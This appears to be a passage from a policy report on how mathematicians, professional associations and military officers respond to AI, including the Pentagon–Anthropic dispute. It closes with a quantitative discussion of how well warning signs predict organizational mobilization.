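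The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which represents national mathematical communities, endorsed the Leiden Declaration on June 2, 2026, the day it appeared (Sorger, 2026, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*). The endorsement was quick because the union's committees had followed the drafting. By late August, more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But *IMU News 138* (International Mathematical Union, 2026) mentions no resolution on AI among the important decisions of the union's General Assembly that July. The assembly next meets in July 2030.

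Events then moved much faster than the union's procedures. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, OpenAI announced on September 8 that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Reactions came within weeks.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| September 10 | European Mathematical Society | Called the result a milestone and raised questions about credit and access |
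| September 11 | 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize | Warned of a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematics |
| September 12 | Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) | Announced its founding |
| September 16 | 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy | Wrote to its president about the pace of AI development |
| September 21 | Nine mathematicians and physicists | Announced an independent group to advise AI companies |

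The medalists wrote their statement after about a week of discussion. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted that they had no time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had. The medalists argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, so a stream of unexplained proofs could harm mathematics. This is close to what Abbott would expect. When software learned to prove theorems, leading mathematicians said the heart of their work was understanding, which software did not yet supply. But the mathematician William Thurston had already argued in 1994, long before machines threatened mathematicians' jobs, that the aim of mathematics is human understanding.

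Mathematicians who wanted more than a statement could join the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members publicly promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-written texts (AHM, *Members*). Membership is free, and the AHM grew from 808 members in early October to 1,008 by October 21 (Actu Alt Plus, *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI*, 2026). Refusing to work with an industry goes further than passing a resolution, which puts the AHM at about level 3. But like the Union of Concerned Scientists, it was a new body, so it was never dormant.

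The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) began when OpenAI approached some of its eventual members about forming a board. They chose to set up an independent group instead. Its members include the president of the American Mathematical Society and the incoming president of the International Mathematical Union. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say beyond ordinary confidentiality.

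AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29. The group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It says companies that continue should release results through independent archives, report how many similar problems their models failed to solve, and help pay for people to understand the proofs. In effect, the group was trying to apply its profession's rules of practice to companies that had never agreed to them.

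A week later OpenAI released more than 700 files. The AHM accused it of ignoring the advisory group's main request and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (Association for Human Mathematics' *Statements*, 2026). When an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, the AHM called for democratic oversight of AI companies and said no mathematician could be fully certain that the proof was correct (Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, two organizations that develop the proof-checking software Lean and its library declared full confidence in the proof and congratulated its author, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The AHM had better grounds for saying that nobody understood the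 proof, which its author had released as computer code without a readable paper.

Apart from the new groups, mathematicians' opposition has stayed at level 2 or below. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reported that the Royal Society hosted a packed meeting on AI and mathematics in late October, with more than 750 people watching online. No established mathematical society is known to have hired lobbyists or gone to court to restrain AI.

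### Associations that want more AI

Some scientific associations have lobbied governments to support AI. In *We need a CERN for AI*, Rueland used interviews, documents and observation to study how a proposal for expensive shared AI research facilities, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, reached senior European Union policymakers. She concluded that three scientific associations put it on the agenda. They used their expertise and reputation to get into policy meetings, and presented the plan in terms officials already used about innovation and European values.

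This was level 3, and it aimed to expand the field rather than defend it. One success isn't enough to tell how often such lobbying works, and the people involved have reason to remember their own part as decisive. The idea also took years to catch on. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, called for a CERN for AI in 2018, and Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, proposed a research council on similar lines in 2024.

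The American Mathematical Society presented AI favorably to Congress before any mathematical society had formally criticized AI companies. In January 2024, its government relations office prepared a brief on AI for Congress. In the accompanying white paper, the society described machines and people as "genuine collaborators" and said AI could enhance human ingenuity rather than replace it. Having told Congress this, and wanting research money from it, the society would find it awkward to demand limits on AI.

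### How long each association took

| Association | First formal act on AI | Highest level reached | Time between them | Likely trigger | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association and its California affiliate | 2018 | 3, in 2024 | Almost six years | Insurers' use of AI to deny care | Both public and territory |
| American Nurses Association | 2022 | 2 | None | None clear | Mainly patients |
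| American Psychological Association | August 2024 | 3, in February 2025 | Six months | A lawsuit over a teenager's death | Both |
| American Bar Association | 2019 | 2 | None | Lawyers' own errors, for its 2024 opinion | Mainly clients and courts |
| Authors Guild | March 2023 | 4, in September 2023 | Six months | AI companies' use of books | Authors' income |
| International Mathematical Union | June 2026 | 2 | None | AI proofs | Both |

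The two associations that acted fastest each faced outsiders who were not bound by the association's rules, and each could file a complaint immediately. Mathematicians also face outsiders, but they have no license to defend, and publishing a correct proof breaks no law. That may explain why they responded in September with pledges and advice instead of a lawsuit, even though many were angry.

### What holds professions back

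Many members of the American Medical Association (AMA) like AI tools. In the AMA's surveys, the share of physicians using AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. The Hospitalist reported that AMA delegates debated AI intensely in June 2024 but could not agree, and postponed a decision until November. They disagreed about insurers' use of AI and even about what to call the technology. It is easier for the AMA to oppose software that replaces doctors, since few members would lose from that stance, and this was roughly its position by 2026.

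Even the AHM makes it optional for members to promise to give up AI in their research, and about a third have not made that promise. A large society that tried to require it would probably lose far more members than it gained.

Financial interests can also discourage a professional association from opposing AI. The AMA earns much of its income by licensing the codes that American doctors use for billing, and since 2021 those codes have covered an automated eye test that needs no doctor to read the images. It therefore has a small financial interest in the spread of some of the tools its delegates worry about. The Leiden Declaration acknowledges that companies have offered mathematicians well-paid jobs and computing power while universities are short of funds. A society whose members depend on that support will find it hard to call for a boycott, even if most of them signed the declaration.

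## The armed forces and AI

Serving military officers see first-hand how AI performs in war, but their profession and the law require much of their public silence. That silence is therefore even weaker evidence of their opinions than a church's or a union's. A doctor who thinks a medical society is too soft on AI can campaign against its leaders or help start a rival group, as some mathematicians did in September 2026, but a serving officer can do neither.

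### What officers may say

Civilian control of the military depends on officers accepting decisions they dislike. By custom, they advise the president and the defense secretary in private, then carry out the decision or leave. A 2008 Defense Department directive lets active-duty members vote and express personal opinions but bars them from campaigning for parties or candidates. Officers who publicly show contempt for the president or Congress can face a court-martial. Federal law has barred military unions since 1978, so American soldiers have no union that could bargain over AI as the Writers Guild did.

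In 1974, the Supreme Court accepted strict limits on soldiers' speech when it upheld the prison sentence of an officer who had publicly urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War. The Court referred to the "fundamental necessity for obedience" in the armed forces (Reason, 2026). An officer corps that keeps to these limits can't openly go beyond level 1 on the five-level scale, however strongly its members feel.

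Retired officers have much more freedom, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to reduce it. In January 2026 he censured Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain who had appeared with other lawmakers in a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. According to the free-speech group FIRE, the Pentagon can reopen a retiree's rank, which helps determine his pension, for "good cause". In February Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the punishment, writing that no court had ever applied the limits on serving members to retirees. The Pentagon appealed (OPB, *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment*, 2026), and appeals judges heard the case in May.

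The case may already have kept some retired officers quiet. In Protect Democracy's *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Officers* (2026), 72 former officials and officers told the appeals court that they knew many veterans who wanted to join public debates but feared reprisal. They were arguing Kelly's side and had reason to stress the danger, but they also expected Hegseth to resent the brief. Not all veterans face the same threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?* notes that Hegseth, who criticized military policy on television for years, left the service too early to count as a retiree.

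### The channels that remain

Serving officers can still influence policy and, more rarely, reveal disagreement.

Congress provides the most open channel. Senators routinely ask nominees for senior commands to promise to give their personal views even when those differ from the administration's. In 2003, in response to a senator's question, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq could take several hundred thousand soldiers. The Pentagon's civilian leaders publicly rejected his estimate. An officer with similar doubts about AI would probably say nothing unless asked.

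Budget requests show what the services want to buy. Their chiefs also send Congress lists of items that the president's budget left out. A request for more testing of AI weapons could be a sign of doubts about them, but the chiefs use these lists to ask for more, so they seldom raise objections there. Officers also write doctrine, the guidance on how forces should fight, but it changes slowly, and civilian officials sign the most important policies.

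Leaks reveal disputes faster. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal's confidential assessment of the war in Afghanistan reached the *Washington Post* while President Obama was still deciding whether to send more troops. But the leaker usually stays anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the document reflects the views of most officers or one faction.

Resignation is the rarest form of protest among officers because it requires the greatest sacrifice. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, retired a year early in 1997 after disagreements with his civilian superiors. Officers who leave this way often say little about their reasons at the time.

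### The 1996 statement on nuclear weapons

On December 4, 1996, two retired generals called for the eventual elimination of all nuclear weapons. Lee Butler had commanded US strategic nuclear forces, and Andrew Goodpaster had been NATO's top commander in Europe. The next day, 61 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries released a similar statement in London. By the Acronym Institute's count, 19 of them were American and 18 Russian. None came from China. One American signer, General Charles Horner, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Allies in the Bid To Ban Nuclear Arms* that the weapons were losing their usefulness and that owning them was immoral.

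The officers had help from Alan Cranston, a former US senator who had campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. He led the effort to gather signatures through the State of the World Forum, a nonprofit with ties to the former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The Forum relied on private donors, though it is less clear who paid for this campaign. Cranston played a role similar to Jeremy Rifkin's in the religious appeals on genetics.

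The statement got attention quickly. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by atomic scientists, wrote in *Military Officers Join Scientists in Abolition Campaign* (1997) that the statement's significance "cannot be overstated". The U.S. Senate took up both statements in *Senate Hearing 105-159*, and critics replied that it was unwise to adopt a goal without knowing whether it was feasible. Butler later pointed to a March 1997 agreement in Helsinki by the United States and Russia to cut their strategic arsenals to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads each, according to the Arms Control Association. But the two governments had been negotiating cuts for years, and they never turned the plan into a treaty. Retired officers from India and Pakistan had signed the statement, and both countries tested nuclear weapons 17 months later.

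The campaign lasted, and within a few years retired American officers joined Catholic, Muslim and other religious leaders in another appeal, the USCCB's *Retired U.S. Military Leaders Join Nation's Clergy*.

### The 2007 report on climate change

The campaign in the second example asked for less than the first and achieved more. In April 2007 eleven retired three- and four-star officers published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, which called climate change a "threat multiplier" for unstable regions. CNA, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US Navy, convened the group. Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official, directed the project, and private foundations paid for it.

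The retired officers testified in Congress within weeks. A defense law that President Bush signed in January 2008 required the Pentagon to consider climate change in its planning, and the Pentagon did so in its 2010 strategy review. The officers were not solely responsible, since senators had introduced a bill on climate and intelligence shortly before the report appeared. The report also didn't lead to limits on emissions. The House narrowly passed a bill to cap them in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

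The results probably differed more because of the requests than because of the signers. The officers in 1996 wanted governments to give up nuclear weapons, while those in 2007 wanted planners to study climate change, which required little sacrifice from anyone. Even that gain depended on civilian support. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would drop its climate work, and the services complied.

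### Whether retired officers change opinion

Experiments suggest that military opinion influences the public somewhat, especially when officers oppose something. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, surveyed about 5,500 Americans on possible military operations. Support for an operation fell by seven percentage points when respondents learned that senior military leaders opposed it, and rose by three when they learned that the leaders favored it. The response was strongest among Republicans.

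The study is only indirect evidence on AI. It described the views of military leaders in general, whereas a real letter is signed by retired officers whom readers may not know or may suspect of partisanship. The questions were also about wars, where officers' expertise is obvious, but many Americans may not think a retired admiral knows more than they do about whether a company should restrict an AI model.

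A seven-point shift in opinion may produce no action, as happened in Battiston and colleagues' petition experiment. Retired officers may have more influence on legislators, who can cite a general's support if accused of weakening national defense. No experiment has tested whether such support affects votes on military AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The main American dispute over military AI began as a contract negotiation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute as a series of decisions by civilians. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon would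 choose and attack targets without human control. The company had no technical means of enforcing those terms.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do.

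On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the company's restrictions on use. If it refused, he said, he might use a wartime production law to compel it, or declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

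The courts have split. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, had told Amodei "we are very close here" on the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a risk. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a separate law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

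### What civilian leaders want and what officers want

In public, the administration objected to a supplier setting the limit on autonomous weapons, but didn't argue for weapons that act alone. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. After an early court victory, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception during an operation.

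That explains why the Pentagon would reject a company veto, but not why it opposed any written limit on uses it said it didn't want. Officials may have expected to want those uses later. In his January 2026 memorandum on AI, Hegseth told officials to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

The officer corps took no collective position. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war with Iran, said that AI helped his staff sift data but that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). His statement matched Parnell's, so it shows that he was willing to repeat his superiors' position but not whether he believed it.

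Officers disagreed openly about autonomous weapons before the dispute. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, told senators that machines should not decide whether to take a human life. In 2021 General John Murray, who led the Army's modernization command, asked whether people could make a hundred separate decisions fast enough to stop a swarm of drones, and whether a human needed to make each one. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves room for both views.

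Abbott's theory of professions suggests that officers would defend human control, since deciding when to use force is the core of their expertise. But officers also answer for the lives of their troops, and if an enemy's weapons react faster than people can, human control may get some of those troops killed. The technology has improved a great deal since 2021, so Selva's and Murray's remarks are a poor guide to how many officers hold each view now.

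### Who took sides

Retired officers took sides within two weeks. In March, 22 former senior military officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden and former Coast Guard head Thad Allen, filed a brief in support of Anthropic. They argued mainly that civilian leaders had misused national security powers and might damage the military's access to good technology, according to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026). Employees of Google and OpenAI argued more directly against autonomous weapons. The American Federation of Government Employees, whose members are civilians, also filed a brief, which no organization of serving soldiers could have done.

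This brief resembles others that retired officers have filed. In the *Brief for Amici Former Army Navy Secys* (2025), former service secretaries and four-star officers entered California's lawsuit over Trump's use of troops in Los Angeles. The Kelly brief followed in April 2026. All three concern the limits of civilian leaders' authority, which suggests that retired officers will act more readily over the abuse of power than over a new kind of weapon. They are most likely to join an AI dispute that involves a possibly illegal order or the punishment of a critic.

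In early March, more than two dozen former defense officials, academics and technology policy leaders wrote to the armed services committees in Congress to ask for rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, as Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics* reported. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who now runs an AI policy group, spoke to reporters about the letter. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, wrote that he sympathized with Anthropic. His view carries particular weight because he sided with the Pentagon when Google employees objected to Maven in 2018.

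Former officials weren't unanimous, and some have interests in the industry. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. But in the Washington appeal, the only outside brief supporting the government came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Former national security officials, including former defense secretary Leon Panetta, supported Anthropic. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (Society for the Rule of Law, 2026) describes one of their briefs.

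These briefs are close to level 4, but they came from individuals, and no large veterans' organization committed itself on military AI in the same way. The signatures also overlap. Hayden signed the Anthropic brief, the letter to Congress and the Kelly brief, so adding up the names would overstate how many retired officers spoke out.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written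 statement from the talks included that commitment.

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The 2026 version is broader but much vaguer. "Involved" could mean that humans approve every target, or that they set up a system that then chooses thousands by itself.

All the accounts came from civilian governments, so they don't show what either country's officers think. But if the administration turned the promise into a directive or an agreement, Congress would have a reason to hold hearings and ask American commanders whether they could fight under it.

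### Signs of a change among officers

Outsiders can watch for several signs, but all are weak. Kuran's problem of hidden preferences is more serious in the armed forces than in any other constituency.

| Sign | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A commander's testimony differs from the administration's position on AI weapons | A senior officer's considered view | Officers usually wait for a senator to ask |
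| A senior officer leaves early over AI | A strong objection | Departures are rare, and the reasons may stay private for years |
| A confidential memo on AI targeting leaks | A dispute inside the services | Nobody outside knows how many officers agree |
| The Pentagon rewrites its rules on autonomous weapons | Which side won | Civilians sign the rules |
| Retired officers publish a letter on AI weapons | Views that serving colleagues may share | Campaigners often organize the letters, and the same people sign them |

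An officer's testimony is the best of these signs because the officer is identifiable, speaks on the record and risks something by disagreeing. Among retired officers, new signers matter more than the number of signers. A letter from twenty people who had left the service in the past two years, had worked with AI weapons and had not signed earlier protests would be better evidence of a change than another hundred names from people who usually sign. Republican signers would matter too, since they would be harder to dismiss as opponents of the president.

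The appeals court's ruling in Kelly's case will affect how to interpret any such letter. If Kelly wins, the risk of speaking will fall for every military retiree at once, and a burst of statements on AI soon afterward might only mean that retirees felt free to say what they had thought for years. If he loses, fewer retired officers may sign anything, even if more of them are worried.

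## Warning signs and how well they predict

Serving officers give few signs of what they think, because law and custom keep them quiet. Churches, unions and professional associations give more, because they publish agendas, register lobbyists and sign contracts with expiry dates. Outsiders can sometimes use these signs to see a decision coming. The value of such a sign depends on how often it comes before a mobilization and how often it appears when nothing follows.

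### Eight signs an outsider can check

| Sign | What to measure | Where to look | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A governing body has a draft position on its calendar | Whether the text names a bill or a budget | Agendas, convention books, committee reports | Weeks to a year |
| The body makes its first AI hire or lobbying registration | The job title, or the bill in the filing | Job advertisements, federal and state lobbying registers | None for level 3, months for level 4 |
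| A hearing or bill touches the body's own field | The stage of the bill and the date of any deadline | Legislative calendars, agency dockets | Days to months |
| AI harms the body's own members | Jobs, income or legal claims lost | Layoff notices, court records, member surveys | Months to years |
| An internal opponent switches sides or loses office | Votes and speeches, compared with earlier ones | Election results, convention records, trade press | Months |
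| A similar body acts | The number of peers at level 3 or 4 | Press releases, lobbying registers | Weeks to about two years |
| An outside funder or organizer appears | Who paid for, drafted and circulated a text | Grant lists, tax filings, press contacts | Days to a year |
| A contract or convention date approaches | The date and the published demands | Contracts, union and church calendars | Years for the date, about two months for the demands |

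Each sign has come before action at least once and misled at least once, though some of the matches are loose.

| Sign | Where it worked | Where it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Draft position | The American Psychological Association adopted an AI policy in August 2024 and appeared before a federal agency six months later | The National Council of Churches voted against nuclear fission in 1979 without a known campaign to follow |
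| First hire or registration | The AFL-CIO had staff working on atomic energy before three unions challenged the Fermi 1 reactor in 1956 | Many clients that first hired AI lobbyists in early 2026 wanted to sell software or follow the news |
| Hearing or bill | The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws led the National Association of Evangelicals to recruit letter writers | The 2026 bill to stop data center construction won open support from only a few unions |
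| Harm to members | AI companies used authors' books, and the Authors Guild sued in 2023 | Fermi 1 partly melted in 1966, and Michigan's union federation lobbied for another nuclear plant five years later |
| Internal opponent | Auto workers replaced their president in March 2023 and struck three carmakers that September | General Jack Shanahan, who had backed the Pentagon against Google's staff, sympathized with Anthropic in 2026, but no large veterans' organization followed |
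| Similar body | One British food chain dropped genetically modified ingredients in 1998, and the biggest chains followed in 1999 | Food workers' unions took a position on nanotechnology in 2007 and European unions did in 2008, but no wider revolt came |
| Outside funder or organizer | Foundations paid for the 2007 report on climate and security, and its signers testified in Congress within weeks | Jeremy Rifkin helped gather about 185 religious signatures against gene patents in 1995, and the dispute soon faded |
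| Contract or convention date | The Writers Guild's contract expired on May 1, 2023, and its members struck the next day | The same guild's next contract expired in 2026, and it settled without a strike |

The Writers Guild offers the clearest comparison because the same union showed the same warning sign with different results. By 2026, health costs had become more urgent than AI, so a forecaster who knows when the contract expires and what the union is demanding still needs to know which demand members would strike for.

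A lobbying registration is probably the most reliable sign and the least useful for early warning. If the filing names an AI bill that the organization wants to change, the organization has already reached level 3, so the filing can only help predict a lawsuit, strike or election campaign.

The internal-opponent row has the weakest evidence. The auto workers replaced their leader, which is different from a leader changing his mind, and Shanahan had already left the Air Force. The sign is still worth including because division among members so often keeps an organization silent.

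No one has tested how the eight warning signs rank, but the best single sign of when a body will mobilize is probably a government decision with a deadline in its own field, as the 1956 reactor permit and the 1980 patent ruling suggest. Harm to members is probably the weakest sign, because the entry rule requires more than a large stake.

### How to score a sign

A fair test of a warning sign starts with a list made in advance. A forecaster names perhaps 100 organizations, one issue, a level of activity and a twelve-month period, and records on January 1 which organizations show the sign. On December 31, someone who has not seen those notes decides which organizations reached level 3 or 4. The count includes the organizations that did nothing.

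Three numbers then determine how much the sign is worth. The base rate, b, is the share of organizations that mobilize in a typical year. The hit rate, h, is the share of mobilizations that the sign preceded. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of quiet years in which the sign appeared anyway. When the sign is present, the chance of mobilization is

hb / [hb + f(1 − b)].

Suppose 5% of organizations mobilize each year, and a sign is present before 70% of mobilizations and in 15% of quiet years. The table applies these rates to 100 organizations over 20 years, or 2,000 organization-years.

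| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization mobilizes | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Organization stays quiet | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
| Total | 355 | 1,645 | 2,000 |

The sign appears 355 times, and mobilization follows 70 times. A sign that seemed strong therefore raises the chance of mobilization from 5% to 19.7%. Most of the alarms are false because quiet years are so much more common than mobilizations that even a small share of them produces most of the alarms. When the sign is absent, the chance falls to 1.8%.

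The same calculation is quicker with odds. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives a ratio of about 4.7, and multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 19 by that ratio gives odds of about 1 to 4. To raise the chance to 50%, a single sign would need a ratio of 19, so a sign with a 70% hit rate would have to appear in fewer than 4% of quiet years.

A second, equally predictive sign would raise the chance from 20% to about 53%, but only if it were independent of the first, and most of the eight signs are connected. A bill in Congress can lead a union to put AI on its convention agenda, hire a lobbyist and attract foundation money within a few months. A forecaster who treated these as four independent signs would be almost certain that the union would mobilize, even if it were still unlikely to.

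Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In this example, someone who always forecast 5% would score 0.0475, and someone who forecast 20% when the sign was present and 2% when it was absent would score about 0.0428. The improvement is only about 10% because the base rate is already a good forecast for the many organizations that stay quiet.

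Measuring the rates takes a long time. With 100 organizations and a 5% annual base rate, a forecaster would see about ten mobilizations in two years. If the warning sign came before seven of them, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

### What famous cases hide

Studying only the cases where a constituency mobilized cannot show whether a warning sign is useful. A historian who looked only at the 100 mobilizations in the table would find that the sign came before 70 of them. The historian would find the same thing if the sign also appeared in 70% of quiet years, but the sign would then have no predictive value. It would produce 1,330 false alarms, and the chance of mobilization when it was present would be 5%, the same as the base rate.

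The nuclear and biotechnology cases have this flaw, and one failure, nanotechnology, can't supply a false alarm rate.

Hindsight also makes it easier to pick a warning sign. The National Council of Churches' 1974 study of plutonium looks like an early warning only because votes followed. Churches set up many study groups that nobody remembers. A historian can also look back as far as needed to find a sign that fits. A forecaster has to set the waiting period in advance, because otherwise a study group could count as a warning for decades.

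### Forecasting instability and war

Researchers who forecast civil wars and coups have dealt with these problems for decades. The best-known model comes from the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to identify, two years ahead, countries that would suffer a civil war, a collapse of democracy or a similar crisis. They found 141 such episodes from 1955 to 2003, in only 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years.

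Because the events were so rare, the researchers borrowed a method from medicine. They matched each of 117 usable cases with three countries in the same region that were stable at the time, then looked for differences between the two groups. A model with only four factors classified slightly more than 80% of each group correctly. The factors were the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries, and state discrimination against a minority.

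They then tested the model on every eligible country from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weight of each factor. Of 21 new crises, 18 occurred in the fifth of countries that the model ranked as most at risk. But 233 country-years in that top fifth stayed stable, so a crisis followed a high ranking only about 7% of the time. That is four times the base rate of 1.7%, but still far too low to predict a crisis in a particular country.

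The test was also less strict than it looks, because the team had chosen the four factors using data that ran to 2003. *The Future is a Moving Target* found that the model's accuracy peaked in those test years and that it performed relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline. The reassessment concluded that the causes of instability change over time, so lessons from the nuclear disputes may not apply to AI.

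*Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compares forecasts that the researchers' own group at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published in 2011 with what happened through 2018. With a probability threshold of 30%, the model identified nearly 70% of wars, with 3.5% false positives. With a threshold of 50%, it identified only 30% of wars, with 0.6% false positives. It missed the wars in Libya and Syria in 2011. The researchers concluded that the model often predicted that a war would occur but not when.

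Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) evaluated forecasts of genocide for 2011 to 2015. The forecasts identified 33% to 50% of cases, depending on the list of genocides used, and correctly classified roughly 90% of countries without a genocide.

| Forecast | Share of events it caught | Share of quiet cases it flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented sign above | 70% | 15% | 4.7 |
| Goldstone and colleagues, crises in 1995–2004 | 86% | 19% | 4.5 |
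| Goldsmith and Butcher, genocide in 2011–2015 | 33–50% | About 10% | 3–5 |
| Nygård and colleagues, wars in 2010–2018 | Nearly 70% | 3.5% | About 20 |

The Oslo forecasts look far better than the others, probably because their count seems to include wars already under way. A country at war this year is likely to be at war next year, so a model can score well by predicting that current wars will continue. Outbreaks in long-peaceful countries are much harder to forecast. A dormant organization resembles those countries because it has no record of action on the issue.

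Changes are hard to forecast even with excellent data. One competition asked teams to predict changes in the number of conflict deaths rather than totals, and PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reported that sophisticated models still had trouble predicting when conflicts would intensify, spread or calm down. A later contest, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), required each forecast to include its own uncertainty, and the organizers published a description of the models before the forecast period began. Anyone forecasting what churches or unions will do could easily do both.

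### Forecasting protests

Protests resemble mobilization more than wars do, and they happen far more often. EMBERS, a system developed for a US intelligence research agency, began forecasting them in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. It used news, blogs, tweets, food prices and exchange rates to produce about 40 warnings a day. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, its reason for protesting and a probability. Every month, MITRE, an independent nonprofit, scored the warnings against a list of protests it had compiled from newspapers.

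In one month of results from *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014), about 69% of the system's warnings matched a protest, the system caught 82% of protests, and warnings came 8.8 days before the newspaper report on average. By the third year, 87% of warnings matched a protest, the system caught 79% of protests, and the average lead time was 9.8 days, according to *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016).

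Forecasts could match protests fairly easily, since the basic rules required only the same country and a date within seven days, and the region had hundreds of protests a month. The researchers therefore compared EMBERS with a simple model that projected the previous three months forward. On a four-point scale for the accuracy of the date, place, group and reason, EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher, or a full point higher when the place had to be within 300 kilometers. In quiet months the simple model did about as well as EMBERS.

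EMBERS's failures are more useful here than its average performance. In June 2013, a rise in bus fares from 3 reais to 3.20 set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS missed the start of the protests but tracked their growth well. About 68% of its warnings in that period came from the part of the system that searched for announcements of planned protests. Muthiah and colleagues explain this pattern by separating the cause of a protest from its timing.

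| | Timing known | Timing unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cause known | Planned events, such as union marches | Sudden protests over long-standing anger |
| Cause unknown | Events that recur on a fixed day | Shocks that nobody foresaw |

EMBERS did best with planned events, because organizers have to tell people where to go and when. Mobilization by a union with an expiring contract or a denomination with a June convention is easier to predict for the same reason. A church reacting to a chatbot scandal would be in the top right box, where a forecaster can know about the grievance for years without knowing which week people will mobilize.

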